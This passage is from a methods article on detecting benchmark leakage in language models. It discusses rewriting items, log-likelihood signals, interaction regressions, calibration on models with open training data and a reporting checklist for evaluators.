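| Suspect benchmark, unfamiliar | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| Clean benchmark, familiar | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| Clean benchmark, unfamiliar | 50% | 46% | 4 |

Familiar items lose 10 points more than unfamiliar ones on the suspect benchmark, and 4 points more on the clean benchmark. Leakage of the clean benchmark's items cannot explain those 4 points, which leaves 6 points on the suspect benchmark that leakage might explain. To make this comparison, the regression also needs an interaction between T, F and the benchmark.

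The comparison also depends on whether the drop is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose rewriting lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for every item. An item that the model solves half the time then loses 12 percentage points, while one that it solves 10% of the time loses only 4. If familiar items are easier, their drop in percentage points will be larger even though b₃ is zero. Evaluators should report the drop on both scales.

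A negative b₃ means that rewriting reduces success more on familiar items than on unfamiliar items of similar measured difficulty and length. It does not establish the cause, because the regression cannot adjust for unmeasured factors, such as how idiomatic the code is. It also does not show which items leaked or how much of the score is inflated. If a model can still use a memorised fix after the rewriting, that part of the inflation will not appear in the drop.

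An interaction of zero also does not rule out leakage. If a model has memorised every item equally well, its scores on all of them may drop by the same amount, and b₁ will capture the whole effect. A straight-line interaction can also miss a curved relationship like the one in the program-repair study, so an evaluator should allow for a curve in advance rather than choose afterwards which part of the range to analyse.

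Estimating an interaction takes much more data than estimating an overall effect. If half the items are familiar, the difference in drop between familiar and unfamiliar items has about twice the standard error of the overall drop. Detecting a difference as large as the overall drop therefore takes about four times as many items as detecting the overall drop itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 16 times as many.

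De Koning and colleagues have published their code and experimental results, so other researchers could fit this kind of model to the results for the four open models. To save effort in future, the team suggests rewriting only the 20% to 25% of items with the lowest NLL. Researchers could still look for drops this way, but they would have no unfamiliar items for comparison, which they need to estimate the interaction. GitBug-Java is too small and too exposed to provide a reliable clean contrast.

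### Four possible outcomes

For each outcome, the table lists the explanations that remain possible and a test that could distinguish them. "Low" and "ordinary" describe NLL relative to matched clean items.

| Outcome | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low NLL and a drop | The model relies on memorised wording; idiomatic or otherwise unusual items cause both signals | Change the correct answer and check whether the model gives the old one; repeat both measurements on clean items matched for style |
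| Low NLL, no drop | The text is easy to predict; the item leaked but did not raise the score, as may have happened with Llemma; the benefit of the leak survives rewriting | Compare scores on a parallel benchmark; change the correct answer |
| A drop, ordinary NLL | The altered items are harder or faulty; the model is brittle; the leak involved solutions, translations or training feedback, as Math-Shepherd's might have | Have people solve both versions; run both on a model known to be clean; measure NLL on the answer and on the final version of the model |
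| Neither | The item did not leak; the model has forgotten it; the tests are too weak; the leak took a form that neither test detects | Plant a known leak in a similar open model and count how often the tests find it |

When only one signal appears, the odds of leakage change little. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for this case was between 0.9 and 1.5. Such a result is mainly useful for choosing the next test.

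If a model's score drops on transformed items but its NLL is ordinary, and the evaluator included only items the model had solved in their original form, the evaluator should have the model attempt the originals again before running any test for leakage.

### Calibration on models with open training data

Researchers can measure real likelihood ratios only on models whose training data they can search. Zhou and colleagues tested perplexity on 1,300 benchmark items, half of which they had found in StarCoder's training data. When they selected between 100 and 1,000 items with the lowest perplexity, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, so choosing at random would have worked at least as well. Low perplexity therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 to 1, well below the 2 in the worked example.

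This was a hard test. The items came from many benchmarks and several programming languages, so differences between kinds of text could hide the effect of leakage. The clean items also seem to be ones that the automatic search flagged and the annotators then rejected. If so, StarCoder had trained on similar text. A comparison within one benchmark might give a better result, but the finding shows that an evaluator cannot assume that low NLL is even weak evidence of leakage.

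To calibrate the two signals together, researchers could search an open model's training data for each benchmark item, measure the item's NLL and performance drop, and count the four combinations of high or low NLL and large or small drop separately for leaked and clean items. The resulting likelihood ratios would already account for any dependence between the signals. StarCoder2 is a natural candidate because its training data are public, but it solved so few Defects4J bugs that researchers would need an easier benchmark.

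The sample has to be fairly large. If 45 of 100 leaked items and 18 of 100 clean items show both signals, the estimated likelihood ratio is 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 4.0. That interval is too wide to distinguish the two scenarios in the worked example. Leaked items may also differ from clean ones in popularity, so it is more reliable to choose items at random, add them to an open model's training data and leave similar items out.

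Like the efficacy of a single test, a likelihood ratio may not carry over to other models or other kinds of leak.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a joint result only if the evaluator gives enough detail for them to look for shared causes. A report should:

- Name the exact version of the model used for each measurement, and cite the developer's own page for its training cutoff.
- State which text the NLL covers (the question, the answer or a whole file) and how the evaluator normalised it.
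- Describe every transformation, the number of edits per item and the checks that the altered items are correct and no harder for people.
- Include items that the model failed in their original form, or make new attempts at the originals after selecting the solved ones.
- Give gains as well as losses, along with the number of attempts per item.
- Explain why the control items should be clean, and test whether a classifier that sees only the text can tell them from the benchmark.
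- Count all four outcomes, for both the suspect and the control items.
- List the likely biases of each signal and the direction in which each would push the result, as Lawlor and colleagues recommend.
- Give the interaction with its confidence interval, in both log-odds and percentage points.
- Say which analyses the evaluator planned in advance and how many were tried.
- Include the uncertainty of any correction. Braun's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after allowing for the variability of the baseline correction.
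- Provide likelihood ratios from a model with known training data, or state that none are available.
- Publish the results for each item, so that others can test explanations the evaluator did not consider.
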